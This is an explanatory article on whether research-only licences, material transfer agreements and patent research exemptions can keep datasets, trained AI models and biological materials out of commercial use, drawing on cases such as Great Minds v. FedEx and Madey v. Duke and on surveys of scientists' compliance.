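# Can research-only restrictions keep data and models out of commercial AI?

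## What is a research-only restriction?

A research-only restriction is a condition that lets people use something for research but not commercially. It may be part of a contract, a licence or a statute, and it may cover a cell line, medical records, photographs or a trained AI model. Universities, biobanks, dataset makers and AI laboratories share things on these terms because they want other researchers to check and extend the work, but also want to keep some control over its commercial use.

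Problems arise when restricted data, or a model built from it, is passed on more than once. Suppose a university laboratory photographs 50,000 diseased leaves, labels each picture with the name of the disease and posts the collection on its website. Visitors must click to agree to use it only for research before they can download it. A student at another university clicks, downloads the pictures and builds a model that can name a disease from a photograph. She posts the model online for anyone to download, with no terms attached. A company downloads the model, adjusts it and uses it in a phone app that it sells to farmers.

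The student promised the laboratory that she would use the photographs for research, and she did. The company made her no promise because she asked for none. It has never dealt with the laboratory and has none of the photographs. Data gathered for research now supports a commercial product, yet it is hard to name anyone who broke their word. Leakage here means that something supplied for research passes into commercial use, whether or not anyone broke a rule. Whether the laboratory has any complaint against the company depends first on what exactly the company took.

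### Datasets, training and weights

A dataset is a collection of examples, in this case pictures and their labels. A model is a mathematical function that turns an input (a picture) into an output (the name of a disease). Training sets the numbers inside that function, and those numbers are the model's weights. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 3*, issued in May 2025, contains an example small enough to write out. A firm wants to predict its sales from its advertising budget and starts from a more or less random guess:

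sales = 2 × advertising + 5,000

Training compares the guesses with the firm's past figures, measures the error and changes the two numbers so as to shrink it:

sales = 50 × advertising + 7,500

The weights are now 50 and 7,500. The past sales figures shaped them but do not appear in the formula, so anyone who has the formula can use it without seeing the firm's records. A modern neural network has billions of weights, and training adjusts them a little at a time over many batches of examples, but the relation between records and formula is similar. The company needed only the student's file because anyone with the weights and the code that gives the model its structure can run the model.

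Data and weights are not completely separate, however, because models sometimes memorise parts of their training data. The U.S. Copyright Office cites research finding that GPT-J, a language model with six billion weights, had memorised at least 1 per cent of a training set of more than 200 million documents. OpenAI told the Office that weights are just "large strings of numbers". News/Media Alliance, a publishers' group, replied that when a model can produce near-identical passages, the effect is the same as if it had kept the originals. Both descriptions can be true of different parts of one model, so someone who takes the weights may also be taking copies of some of the data.

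What the company did when it "adjusted" the student's model was fine-tuning, which means further training on a smaller dataset for a particular task. Fine-tuning does not require the original data, as Creative Commons explains in *Copyright & Generative AI Training* (2026). (Creative Commons is a nonprofit that publishes free, standard copyright licences.)

A derivative is something made from an earlier thing. In ordinary speech, the student's model is a derivative of the photographs, and the app is a derivative of the model. Copyright lawyers use the word more narrowly. Creative Commons licences use the term "Adapted Material", which covers a modified work only if the modification needed permission under copyright or a similar right. The clear cases are works that still contain the original. Under Creative Commons' *NonCommercial interpretation*, a video that uses a song under a noncommercial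 licence cannot be sold as a whole, even if the footage has no such restriction. It is much less clear that the student's weights still contain the leaf photographs in the way the video contains the song.

### Contract, property right and control

The laboratory's click-through terms are a contract, and so is a material transfer agreement (MTA), under which one institution sends another research materials or, in some cases, data. The parties to a contract can agree to nearly any terms, including terms on facts or cells that copyright doesn't protect, but the contract generally binds only those who agreed to it. The laboratory could have made the student promise to impose the same terms on anyone who took her model. If she had forgotten to do so, the laboratory would have had a claim against her, but still no contract with the company.

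Unlike a contract, a copyright or patent gives its owner a right against everybody, including people who have agreed to nothing. A licence is permission to use what the right covers, and a research-only licence withholds permission for commercial use. Someone who copies the leaf photographs to sell them infringes the laboratory's copyright even if they never clicked to accept any terms. Creative Commons licences build on this right by automatically giving every recipient an offer from the original licensor, however many times the file has been passed on. Anyone who breaks the terms loses permission automatically, and regains it automatically only by fixing the violation within 30 days of discovering it. If the laboratory had used such a licence and the student had reposted the photographs, a company that copied them from her would have had to take the laboratory's terms into account.

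But a right of this kind extends only as far as the law that creates it. Copyright protects a photograph of a leaf, for example, but not the fact that a certain blight produces brown rings. Legislatures also make exceptions. A research exemption lets researchers do without permission what would otherwise infringe a patent or a copyright. This creates a research-only restriction without a licence, because companies still need permission. Other exceptions are broad enough to cover companies, and where one applies, the user may ignore the conditions of a Creative Commons licence. Creative Commons tells AI developers that following a noncommercial term would mean keeping every stage free of commercial gain, from copying the data to sharing the trained model. It adds that this cautious approach probably goes beyond what the law and the licences require.

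A provider can also keep the samples, data or model and share only results. A biobank can leave its samples in the freezer and run tests on request. According to the U.S. Copyright Office, OpenAI and Anthropic keep their models on cloud services, where customers send requests and receive answers but never receive the weights. This kind of control needs no law, and it works even on people who have not read the terms. Gated access, which limits release to people who have been approved or have accepted terms, is weaker. Meta published the code of its Llama 3.1 model but required an account and a licence agreement for the weights. Such a gate mainly gets users to agree to a contract. Once someone has downloaded the file, the gate can't prevent them from passing it on, and a file, unlike a vial of antibody, does not run out. In September 2026 Creative Commons told rightsholders in its *CC License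 Guidance* that the only way to guarantee that no AI uses a work is not to share it.

### What "commercial" refers to

Even a restriction that binds everyone must distinguish research from commerce, and the word "commercial" is too ambiguous to do this. It can describe the user (a company), the purpose (profit) or the result (a product). Three ordinary cases would be classified differently depending on which of these the provider meant.

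| Case | Is the user a company? | Is the purpose profit? | Is the result a product? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company trains a model on the leaf photographs and publishes a paper | Yes | Only indirectly | No |
| A professor trains a model at a university, then founds a spin-out to sell it | Not at first | Depends on her plans when she trained it | Yes |
| A nonprofit gives a model away and firms build it into their software | The nonprofit is not; the firms are | Not for the release; yes for the firms | The model is free; the firms' software is for sale |

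A ban on commercial users would block the company's paper, even though it may be the kind of research the laboratory hoped for, and would let the professor continue until she incorporated. A ban on commercial products would allow the paper but restrict the spin-out. A test of purpose seems the most sensible of the three, but it is the hardest to apply because it depends on what someone intended, perhaps years before there was a product to sell.

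The US Copyright Office has considered similar cases under fair use, the US doctrine by which courts excuse some copying without permission. Courts weigh, among other things, whether the use is commercial, and the Office concluded that this should depend on the specific use and not on the status of the organisation. A company that publishes a paper or gives its weights away may be too far removed from any profit for the copying to count as commercial, unless it also puts the same model into a paid service. A nonprofit that sells subscriptions to a dataset is acting commercially. Where one organisation assembles the data, another trains the model and another sells it, the Office would look at the financial relationships between them. These conclusions don't settle what a particular licence means, but they suggest that classifying uses by whether the user is a company gets too many cases wrong.

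Creative Commons also defines its restriction by purpose. Three of its six licences carry a NonCommercial term, which it defines as "not primarily intended for or directed towards commercial advantage or monetary compensation". The term allows more users than a research-only restriction, including teachers and hobbyists, but it is a very common attempt to separate commercial from noncommercial use. Creative Commons interprets the term as applying to the use rather than the type of user, so a company may rely on the licence for a noncommercial use, and a charity's use does not automatically qualify. The definition includes "primarily" because hardly any activity is completely unconnected to commerce. Apart from one provision on file-sharing without payment, it does not list permitted and forbidden uses, and Creative Commons thinks writing such a list would be a mistake.

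For Creative Commons' *Defining "Noncommercial"* (2009), the market research firm Netpop surveyed Americans who make or use online content about what they understood commercial and noncommercial use to mean. Among those who defined commercial use in their own words, 73 per cent of creators and 76 per cent of users described it as use that makes money. No majority agreed on what noncommercial use is, yet more than seven in ten believed that other people distinguished the two as they did.

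Netpop then had people rate particular uses from 1 (definitely noncommercial) to 100 (definitely commercial). Uses that make money scored about 90. Use in a school's course materials scored 33.5 among creators and 44.0 among users when the school charged no tuition, and 56.3 and 57.4 when it did. Charging tuition thus moved the scores past the middle of the scale, although the fee has nothing to do with the work itself. Only 13 per cent of creators and 23 per cent of users considered even charitable use by a nonprofit definitely noncommercial.

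When Netpop showed them the Creative Commons definition, 87 per cent of creators and 85 per cent of users found it the same as their own or compatible with it. But Creative Commons suspected that people agreed because they were reading "no money changes hands" into a text that does not contain it. The users who rejected the definition mostly objected to "primarily", since they considered any paid use commercial. The uncertainty also comes up in practice. In a separate poll of volunteers already close to Creative Commons, whose answers can't be generalised, half of the creators had been contacted by someone asking whether a certain use of their noncommercial work was acceptable. The survey is old and concerned online content in general, not AI training. But if people disagree this much about use by a school that charges tuition, they are unlikely to agree about use by a spin-out.

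Courts have had to apply the definition to a case in which a business made copies for schools' noncommercial use. Great Minds, a nonprofit, sells a mathematics curriculum called Eureka Math as books and also releases it free under a Creative Commons noncommercial licence. School districts took the free version to FedEx shops and paid for copies. Great Minds demanded royalties from FedEx and, when FedEx refused, sued for copyright infringement in 2016. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, decided the case in *Great Minds v. FedEx Office & Print Services, Inc.* (2018).

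FedEx conceded that its copying was commercial and that it would have broken the licence had it been a licensee in its own right. Great Minds never alleged that the schools' own use went beyond the terms. Its best argument was that the licence is automatically offered to every recipient, so FedEx became a licensee by receiving the materials and had to be noncommercial itself. The Second Circuit answered that this reading would also make every teacher who handled a worksheet a separate licensee. A school acts through other people, and the court saw no basis in the licence for distinguishing an employee at the school's copier from a copy shop that the school hires. FedEx was the schools' agent, so the schools' purpose determined whether the copying was allowed. The court also distinguished earlier rulings against copy shops, partly because FedEx had sold a copying service and not ready-made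 copies of the work.

By the same reasoning, a university could probably rent a commercial cloud service to train a model on noncommercial data, though the judges were not deciding such a case. The company with the leaf app could not use this argument, because nobody hired it to carry out the student's research and it sells the app on its own behalf.

The ruling also makes the provider responsible for stating its restrictions. The Second Circuit observed that Great Minds could have written a licence that excluded paid contractors but had not, and the court would not infer that exclusion. A laboratory that objects to use by corporate researchers, hired contractors or a later spin-out would be wise to name each of them in its terms.

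## How does a material transfer agreement keep samples out of commerce?

Biologists have put research-only restrictions into contracts for decades. Their standard text is the *Uniform Biological Material Transfer Agreement* (UBMTA), which the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) published in 1995. It is short, with eleven definitions and fifteen terms.

Scientists had long sent each other cells and reagents without paperwork, but universities began to attach MTAs to what they sent out. NIH's *Report of the National Institutes of Health Working Group on Research Tools* (1998) traced the change to the rise of biotechnology companies from the mid-1970s and to laws that encouraged universities to patent their discoveries and license them to firms. Each university used its own form, and the University of Washington estimated that it received about 1,000 MTAs a year, each of which someone had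 to read. NIH and the university technology managers who helped draft the UBMTA hoped it would let institutions settle the terms once and stop arguing about them.

### Signing once, then sending letters

Once a university has signed the UBMTA as a master agreement, each shipment needs only an implementing letter of about a page. The letter names the two organisations and the two scientists, describes the material, and can add an end date and a fee to cover the cost of preparing and sending the material. The recipient also certifies that its organisation has signed an unmodified copy of the UBMTA. The provider's scientist sends the material once the signed letter comes back.

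The certification is needed because a scientist often has no authority to sign contracts for a university. NIH called this assurance critical, since an organisation that is not a party to the UBMTA may not be bound by it. A provider of leaf photographs who relies on a student clicking to accept the terms has no such assurance that the university is bound. A university that has signed the master agreement does not have to use it, and either side can still insist on special terms for a sample that looks valuable.

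### What the terms cover

Cells divide, so a contract that covered only the contents of the original vial would soon cover very little. The UBMTA therefore defines "material" as three things:

- **Original material** is whatever the implementing letter describes.
- **Progeny** are its unmodified descendants, for example the new cells that appear when the supplied ones divide.
- **Unmodified derivatives** are functional parts of the original, or products that it expresses. A protein that the supplied DNA encodes is one example, and a purified fraction of the sample is another.

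The provider keeps ownership of all three. A modification is something new that the recipient makes and that contains the material. The recipient owns the modification, but the provider still owns the material inside it. The recipient owns outright anything else it makes using the material.

The recipient may use the material only for teaching and academic research, and only in the named scientist's laboratory. The recipient needs the provider's written consent to share it, even with a colleague in the same building. If anyone else asks for a sample, the recipient must refer the request to the provider, who agrees to supply other scientists who want to replicate the work if stocks allow. As long as everyone complies, nobody gets the material without a contract with the provider. This closes the gap that let the student's model reach the app company.

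The rules for sharing modifications are slightly looser. The recipient may give them to other nonprofit organisations for research and teaching, under a new implementing letter or an agreement that protects the provider at least as well. The recipient needs the provider's written consent to supply them for commercial purposes.

The definition of "commercial purposes" combines tests of who uses the material, what they use it for and what results. It covers any sale, licence or transfer of the material or a modification to a for-profit organisation. It also covers certain activities by anyone, including the university: contract research, manufacturing products for general sale, screening compound libraries (testing large collections of chemicals for possible drugs), and research that results in a transfer to a company. Academic research that a company pays for is commercial only if it involves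 one of the listed activities. A recipient with commercial plans must negotiate a licence in advance, and the provider may refuse or may already have promised exclusive rights to someone else.

If a recipient breaks these terms and gives the cells to a company, the provider may have a claim against the company even though the company signed nothing, because the provider still owns the cells. But the provider has to find out first, and the UBMTA gives it no right to inspect the recipient's laboratory. The agreement also sets no penalty for breach. The provider can end the agreement on 30 days' notice, after which the recipient must stop using the material and, if told to, return or destroy what is left. A recipient that has done nothing wrong can usually ask for up to a year to finish its research first.

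The agreement also ends if the material becomes generally available, for example through a reagent catalogue. The recipient then has to follow only the least restrictive terms on which anyone offers it, so a provider that lets one distributor sell it without restrictions in effect relaxes the terms for every recipient.

### A cell line and two proteins

Suppose a laboratory in Boston sends a cell line to a laboratory in Chicago under the UBMTA. The Chicago laboratory grows more of the cells and isolates a protein that nobody had noticed they make. It then inserts a gene of its own into some of the cells. Those cells begin to produce a second protein, which the laboratory also purifies.

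| Item | Who owns it? | Who may pass it on? | Who may sell it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cells Boston sent (original material) | Boston | Boston; Chicago only with Boston's written consent | Boston, or a firm it licenses |
| The cells Chicago grew from them (progeny) | Boston | As above | As above |
| The first protein, which the supplied cells make (unmodified derivative) | Boston | As above | As above |
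| The cells with Chicago's gene (modification) | Chicago, except for Boston's material inside them | Chicago, to nonprofits for research and teaching, on equally protective terms | Chicago, with Boston's written consent and probably a licence |
| The second protein, which Chicago's gene encodes and which contains none of Boston's material | Chicago | Chicago, to anyone | Chicago, but making it for general sale in the modified cells needs Boston's agreement |

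Boston owns the first protein even though Chicago discovered it. Chicago can apply for patents on inventions it makes using the cells, so it could hold a patent on a protein while Boston owns the tubes of that protein in Chicago's freezer.

Chicago may distribute the second protein "without restriction", including to a company. But using the modified cells to manufacture a product for general sale counts as a commercial purpose, so Chicago would need a licence to produce the protein that way. It could instead put its gene into a cell line from another supplier. Neither the protein nor the process would then include anything of Boston's, and the UBMTA would give Boston no share.

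The UBMTA also doesn't restrict what people learn from the cells. Chicago may publish its findings, and a company that reads the paper and makes the second protein itself owes Boston nothing under the agreement. The restriction applies only where the physical material is present. If the leaf laboratory had used similar terms, they would have covered the student's weights only to the extent that the weights contain the photographs, and people dispute whether they do.

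### Reach-through terms

Some providers also want a reach-through term, which claims rights in what the recipient later makes with the material, even if the product contains none of it. With such a term, Boston could collect a royalty on the second protein no matter whose cells produced it. Other versions give the provider ownership of later inventions, an automatic licence to use them, or the first option to license them. The National Academies' *Finding the Path* (1999) described such requests as often the greatest stumbling block for universities. A technology transfer official at the University of California said in it that these requests had become common only in the previous five years or so.

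Firms told NIH's working group why they wanted reach-through terms. Some provide molecules, such as receptors, that play a part in a disease and help researchers find drugs. A firm may spend heavily to identify one, but its patent on the molecule often does not cover a drug that someone else finds by using it. If a university borrows the molecule and discovers the drug, the firm may get nothing. The firm could charge a large fee at the start, but few universities or small companies could pay it. A reach-through term delays payment until a user discovers something of commercial value. Most academic users never will, so the rare one who does pays for the rest. Drug companies also worried that a university might patent a new use of their own compound and then block them from developing it.

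Universities made similar demands when they were the providers, and a lawyer for a small biotechnology company said that they "want it both ways". Several major universities routinely sought royalties from firms on products developed with university tools, while complaining about the same terms in the agreements they received.

A research project uses many tools, and the legal scholar Rebecca Eisenberg told Lisa Seachrist of the trade publication BioWorld that a few royalties of half a per cent or one per cent soon add up to a large part of a university's rights. Ten tools at 1 per cent each would take a tenth of a product's sales, before counting the cost of clinical trials, and a drug company might decide not to develop the product. Exclusive rights conflict even sooner, because a university can't promise the same future invention to two providers. The university may also lose sponsors,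 since a firm has little reason to fund research whose results already belong to someone else.

In guidelines for the institutions it funds, NIH (1999) advised against most reach-through terms. One commenter had objected that these terms let universities get materials cheaply. NIH accepted that this was a motive but thought the resulting tangle of obligations caused the access problem. It considered a royalty appropriate where a company sells the tool or builds it into a product. Where a company only uses the tool in its own research, a university could charge a signing fee or an annual fee, but a royalty on a final product that doesn't incorporate the tool would discourage people from using the tool.

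NIH also rejected contracts that reach the same result less obviously, by defining the provider's "materials" to include every derivative, every improvement, or anything that could not have been made without the sample. It called such definitions unacceptable for research it funds because they would give the provider title to the recipient's inventions, contrary to the Bayh-Dole Act, the 1980 law on inventions made with federal money. NIH did allow a company supplying a unique material that is not reasonably available elsewhere to ask for an option to license inventions arising directly from the material's use.

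NIH's 1999 guidelines were a grants policy, not a regulation, although NIH reserved the right to make them a condition of particular awards. They encouraged universities to let companies use NIH-funded tools internally with as few conditions as possible, and to treat product development and sale separately. Under the UBMTA, by contrast, giving a modification to a company is commercial whatever the company does with it.

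Reach-through terms are also almost impossible to enforce, according to Bubela, Guebert and Mishra (2015) in *Use and Misuse of Material Transfer Agreements*. A provider would have to find out, perhaps a decade later, that its sample had contributed to a product that contains no trace of it.

### Repositories that do not negotiate

A standard contract saves time only if people use it unchanged. NIH found in 1998 that many universities had signed the UBMTA but few seemed to use it, even for routine exchanges. By 2015 it had 532 signatories, yet Bubela and colleagues noted that the University of California was sending out a modified version, which each recipient then had to review. Repositories avoid this problem because they act as intermediaries between providers and recipients and can refuse to discuss the wording.

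Addgene, a nonprofit in Massachusetts, distributes plasmids, which are small rings of DNA that biologists use to carry genes into cells. The depositor's university signs an agreement that lets Addgene distribute the plasmid, usually under the UBMTA. When another laboratory orders it, that laboratory's university signs the MTA electronically. Universities may correct a name or an address, but the terms "cannot be negotiated" (Addgene, *Can our office edit or change the terms of the MTA*). In 2018 the process took two days on average, and Addgene had handled more than 200,000 MTAs (Nielsen, Bubela and colleagues, 2018, *Provenance and risk in transfer of biological materials*).

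Addgene also commits in its deposit agreement to report to the provider at least quarterly on who has received the material. A scientist whose colleague wants the same plasmid can tell them to order it from Addgene, so complying with the ban on onward transfer takes only a little time. But the reports cover only deliveries from Addgene, not what happened to a tube after it arrived.

The Jackson Laboratory, a nonprofit in Maine, supplies nearly 12,000 strains of laboratory mice, many of them donated by other institutions. As Bubela and colleagues described its best-known safeguard, the laboratory sent mice to a company only after hearing that the company and the depositor's institution had completed a material transfer agreement (MTA), while academic researchers received mice under a simple notice. The depositor decided whether to supply industry at all, and the laboratory did not have to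 judge anybody's intentions.

That rule now applies to only some strains. According to The Jackson Laboratory's *Technology Transfer FAQ*, the laboratory holds certain orders until the donor confirms that the paperwork is complete, and it will not sell some strains to companies on any terms. For other strains, it no longer controls access. It reminds customers that they must have a licence, but it ships the mice without ever learning whether they obtained one.

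The Jackson Laboratory has also made commercial access easier. Under its *JAX Leap Licensing for Institutions*, a company signs one agreement to get access to every strain in the scheme. The donor can take a royalty on each mouse, which gives it less reason to claim a share of the company's discoveries.

The Jackson Laboratory's *General terms and conditions* (2025) apply to all its customers and treat accepting a delivery as agreement, so no signature is necessary. Companies may use the mice, but only for internal research. A customer who has bred or engineered a new strain from them may give it to a collaborator for internal research. If the collaborator is not already a customer of the laboratory, the two must either sign an agreement at least as restrictive as these terms or ask the laboratory for help. Genetic data that the laboratory supplies with a mouse counts as part of the mouse,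 but customers own the data they generate themselves. The terms have no equivalent of the UBMTA's rule against supplying companies, so a company could buy mice for research, measure them and keep the measurements.

Addgene and the Jackson Laboratory both depend on being the easiest place to get the material. Their position is strong for mice, because breeding and maintaining a strain is expensive. Kahl, Molloy and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Opening options for material transfer* that it is weaker for plasmids. The DNA sequences of Addgene's plasmids are available on its website and in other public databases, and a company with enough money can have the DNA made from scratch. The UBMTA's restrictions had kept companies from ordering most of the collection directly, but this mainly held back small companies that could not afford to have the DNA made.

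### The case for lighter terms

Much of the literature on MTAs argues that they restrict too much. Bubela and colleagues argue that an agreement should be only as complicated as the risks and likely benefits justify. Most materials for early research have little commercial value, and lawsuits over MTAs are so rare that Bubela and colleagues doubt universities monitor their agreements at all. Universities would therefore lose very little by using a simple letter, or no agreement, for these materials. Careful drafting is warranted for materials that go to companies or will be used in patients.

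Providers cannot always tell academic research from product development when a sample ships, because one can turn into the other years later. Bubela and colleagues accept this, and suggest that agreements for materials with clinical or commercial prospects should require the parties to renegotiate when the nature of the research changes.

Nielsen and colleagues go further and argue that most MTAs need do little more than record where a material came from and where it went. They blame the complexity on university offices that overestimate the risk of being sued or missing a profitable invention. They make exceptions for commercial projects, biobanks, and tissue from indigenous donors who have agreed only to particular uses. Their examples of good practice are Addgene and the BioBricks Foundation, a nonprofit that promotes open biotechnology. Staff from both organisations co-wrote the paper.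 There is good evidence that fixed terms speed up delivery, but weaker evidence on whether they affect what recipients do afterwards, since hardly anyone checks.

The BioBricks Foundation led the drafting of the *Open Material Transfer Agreement* (OpenMTA), a standard contract that allows any lawful use, including commercial use, and lets recipients pass the material on without asking. It keeps the UBMTA's definitions of progeny, derivatives and modifications almost word for word. Providers can still require acknowledgement and notice of each onward transfer. Kahl and colleagues, who introduced the agreement, described students who build organisms for an international genetic engineering competition, share the parts freely, and then find that they cannot use those parts in their own company.

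The OpenMTA lets a laboratory modify a material it receives, such as a plasmid, and distribute the result on stricter terms. Kahl and colleagues argue that this flexibility supports broad use of the materials, even where stricter terms suit the modified version. They don't recommend the agreement for materials that are scarce or subject to strict biosecurity rules.

The OpenMTA has not replaced the older UBMTA. Addgene's *Technology Transfer Overview* now includes sample copies of both, along with a separate agreement for industry. AUTM, the association of university technology managers that helped to create the UBMTA, still recommends it in its *MTA Templates* for proprietary biological materials whenever possible. Some universities have adopted "no MTA" policies, but the BioBricks Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions* explain that a transfer without a written agreement under these policies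 is presumed to follow the UBMTA's terms. A scientist who receives a sample this way may therefore be subject to a ban on commercial use without having seen it.

Some providers have added restrictions on particular commercial uses. ATCC (2026), a large repository of cells and microbes, requires for-profit buyers of certain materials to sign an addendum before using them in screening. The UBMTA has classed screening as a commercial activity since 1995.

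## Did scientists keep to patent exemptions and transfer agreements?

Surveys suggest that academic scientists mostly ignored patents and that patent owners mostly let them. A biologist can infringe a patent without knowing it exists, just by repeating a method described in a journal. Research exemptions excuse some of this use, but the American exemption is so narrow that most university research falls outside it. Laboratories have to ask for materials such as cell lines, which gives the provider a chance to set terms. Getting materials from other laboratories was harder than using patented methods, and many scientists sent materials out without the agreements their universities required.

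### What American patent law excuses

In the United States, judges created an experimental-use defence for people who use a patented invention without permission. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears patent cases, first considered it in *Roche v. Bolar* (1984). Bolar, a generic drug maker, wanted to sell its own version of a Roche sleeping pill as soon as Roche's patent expired, so it began the tests that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires while the patent was still in force. The court called the defence "truly narrow", according to the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's article *Madey v. Duke University*. The defence protects only use "for amusement, to satisfy idle curiosity, or for strictly philosophical inquiry", so it did not cover Bolar's tests, which had a business purpose.

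The Federal Circuit was following an earlier ruling about a federal agency that tested patented helicopters. The government was liable because testing helicopters was part of the agency's legitimate business, even though the agency sold nothing. The same reasoning was later applied to universities. John Madey, a physicist, ran a laser laboratory at Stanford and owned patents on some of its equipment, which he took to Duke University when he moved there. He left Duke after a dispute about a decade later, and sued when the university kept using the equipment.

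Duke argued that it was a nonprofit doing academic research. The Federal Circuit held in *Madey v. Duke University* (2002) that this was not enough. It reasoned that research is part of a university's business because it educates students, attracts staff and brings in grants, so an act that furthers this business is not idle curiosity. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2003. A licence for noncommercial research would probably have covered much of what Duke's physicists were doing, but the patent defence did not, because it excludes uses that serve the institution's work even if nobody makes money from them.

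Congress had meanwhile dealt with Bolar's problem in the Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984, which created a safe harbour for using a patented invention in ways "reasonably related" to developing and submitting information to the FDA. The Supreme Court read this broadly in *Merck v. Integra* (2005). Merck had paid the Scripps Research Institute, a nonprofit, to do early laboratory work with molecules that Integra had patented. The Court held that the safe harbour can cover experiments done long before any human trial, even on compounds that are never submitted to the FDA, if the researchers have a reasonable basis for thinking the results will be relevant to an application. Basic research with no particular drug in view does not qualify, so a company testing a drug has more protection under American law than a university biologist who is not testing one.

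### Research on an invention and research with it

Patent laws in most European countries instead exempt experiments that relate to the subject matter of the invention. A laboratory may study a patented invention to find out how it works, whether it works as the patent describes, or how to improve it, but may not use it as a tool for studying something else. Lawyers call the first research *on* an invention and the second research *with* it.

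The distinction between research on an invention and research with it has little to do with commerce. German courts have allowed companies to run clinical trials of a patented drug, even when they aim to sell a product, because the trials produce new knowledge about the drug. A university that uses a patented instrument to study an unrelated disease has no such defence, even if it has no commercial aim. Belgium is an exception because its exemption for scientific purposes also covers research with the invention.

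Research tools, which scientists use to investigate other things, do badly under both systems. For example, Allele Biotechnology, a small Californian company, holds a patent on mNeonGreen, a very bright fluorescent protein. A laboratory that altered the protein to make it brighter would be doing research on it. During the Covid-19 pandemic, laboratories instead did research with it, using it to test for antibodies. They mixed a patient's serum with a coronavirus engineered to make infected cells glow, then added the mixture to cells. As Weintraub's *Pfizer and BioNTech Claim Immunity from COVID-19 Vaccine Testing IP Claim* (2021) explains, cells that stayed dark had escaped infection, so the patient had antibodies. The usual European exemption would not cover this use.

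In October 2020 Allele sued Pfizer and BioNTech over the tests they had run on their vaccine, and Regeneron over its antibody treatment. Pfizer and BioNTech relied on the safe harbour. According to Law360's *Pfizer Says It's Immune From Vaccine Testing IP Claims*, they also noted that Allele was not accusing them of putting the protein in the vaccine or using it to make the vaccine. That helped to show that they had used the protein only for testing, but it also pointed to a weakness in their defence, because a fluorescent protein that never enters a patient does not itself need FDA approval. In *Proveris v. Innovasystems* (2008), the Federal Circuit had refused to apply the safe harbour to a patented device for measuring drug sprays, partly because the device itself did not need that approval.

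The Californian judge relied heavily on *Proveris* in refusing to dismiss the case in May 2021. The law firm Proskauer, in *A Guiding Light for the Research Safe Harbor and Research Tools*, considered it still unsettled whether the safe harbour excludes all research tools. Allele agreed to drop the Californian suit in January 2022. In New York, Regeneron conceded some infringement in 2023 but argued that the safe harbour limited its liability. Judge Philip Halpern rejected that defence in October 2024, before trial, the lawyers Popovski and Ivanovic (2024) reported. He wrote that mNeonGreen "is not a 'patented invention'" under the safe harbour, according to Bloomberg Law's *Regeneron ‘Safe Harbor’ Argument Rejected in Covid Cocktail Suit* (2024).

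Regeneron and Allele reached a settlement in principle that December, and the Federal Circuit dismissed Regeneron's appeal by agreement in *Allele Biotechnology v. Regeneron* (2024). So no appeals court reviewed the ruling, and other trial judges are free to disagree with it. Unlike most owners of research tools, Allele did not have to search laboratories for evidence of use. It alleged that Pfizer and BioNTech had referred to mNeonGreen several times in their own application to the FDA.

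### How often scientists looked for patents

An association of medical colleges told the Supreme Court in a brief that the *Madey* ruling would encourage patent owners to bring claims that could frustrate university research (quoted by Weschler in the New York University Law Review). Walsh, Cho and Cohen looked for signs that this had happened in *Where Excludability Matters* (2007).

In the autumn of 2004 Walsh and colleagues sent a questionnaire to 1,125 randomly sampled biomedical researchers in universities, hospitals, government laboratories and nonprofit institutes. They call all of these researchers "academics". Of those eligible, 414 (40 per cent) replied. A second sample produced 93 replies from academics working on three proteins, CTLA-4, EGF and NF-κB. Companies, universities and the US government held many patents in these fields, so any obstruction was more likely to show up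 there.

Walsh and colleagues took the names from the membership lists of scientific societies and kept university and nonprofit researchers only if they worked at one of the 70 institutions that received the most NIH money. The results therefore describe well-funded laboratories better than small ones. In a check on a smaller group, people who answered had about as many patents and publications as people who didn't.

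Only 5 per cent of the random sample regularly checked for patents that might cover their research, and 2 per cent had started doing so in the two years since *Madey*. Twenty-two per cent of respondents had received a warning from their institution to take care over patents, compared with 15 per cent five years earlier. Those who received a warning were only slightly more likely to check for patents than those who did not (5.9 per cent against 4.5 per cent).

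Only 32 of 381 researchers (8 per cent) believed they had used someone else's patented knowledge in the previous two years. Twenty-four of them asked the owner for permission. Four changed their approach because they had trouble getting access, five lost more than a month, and nobody abandoned a project. Of the 23 who answered a question about fees, 22 paid nothing and one paid at most $100.

These figures don't measure how much infringement took place, because researchers who never look for patents don't know how many they have infringed. Walsh and colleagues suspect that the true share was well above 8 per cent. The figures also don't show how many researchers were within their rights, and few would have had a defence after *Madey*. In earlier interviews, academics had often said that a research exemption protected them, but the courts did not recognise the rule they were following. Patent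 owners seldom corrected them, and only 5 per cent of respondents knew of a letter notifying them or their institution of a relevant patent.

In the three heavily patented fields, between 15 and 24 per cent of researchers, depending on the protein, knew that they needed access to a patent. Three of the 93 researchers had dropped a project because of a patent. Patents therefore stopped few academics even where owners had the most reason to act, though the estimates are rough because the sample had only about 30 people in each field.

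Joseph Straus and colleagues found something similar in Germany, where they interviewed 25 companies, research institutes and clinical institutions in 2001 and 2002. According to Eisenberg (2008), in *Noncompliance, Nonenforcement, Nonproblem?*, they heard that people infringed patents on research tools "behind locked laboratory doors", generally without the owners' knowledge. Some scientists may not have understood that using the tools raised a legal question. In an Australian study that Eisenberg also reviews, some respondents, particularly at universities, admitted using patented tools without a licence.

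People who sell something behave differently. Walsh and colleagues surveyed industry scientists separately, and 60 per cent of them checked for patents. Patents also affected laboratories that run genetic tests, many of which belong to universities and hospitals but provide a service to patients. Mildred Cho and colleagues interviewed 132 directors of such laboratories in the United States. Eisenberg reports that a patent owner or licensee had contacted 65 per cent of the laboratories about possible infringement, a quarter had stopped offering a test because of a patent or licence, and 53 per cent had decided not to develop one. These laboratories were easy for patent owners to find, because a testing service has to tell doctors what it offers, and there was money to collect from them.

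### How often they got materials

About three quarters of the academics in the random sample had asked for a research material in the previous two years. The survey counted data, software and unpublished findings as materials, but these made up only about 15 per cent of requests. Eighteen per cent of requests to other academics went unfilled, as did 33 per cent of requests to companies.

| | Patents on research inputs | Materials |
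|---|---|---|
| Who asked the owner? | 6% of researchers in two years | About 75% of researchers in two years |
| Did the owner charge? | One in 23 cases, at most $100 | In 7% of transfers from academics and 15% from companies |
| How often did work stop or slip by more than a month? | For about 1% of researchers, because of a patent | For 8% of requests, while the parties negotiated an MTA |
| Did researchers abandon projects? | None did | 0.22 projects per researcher in two years because an academic did not supply something, and 0.27 because a company did not |

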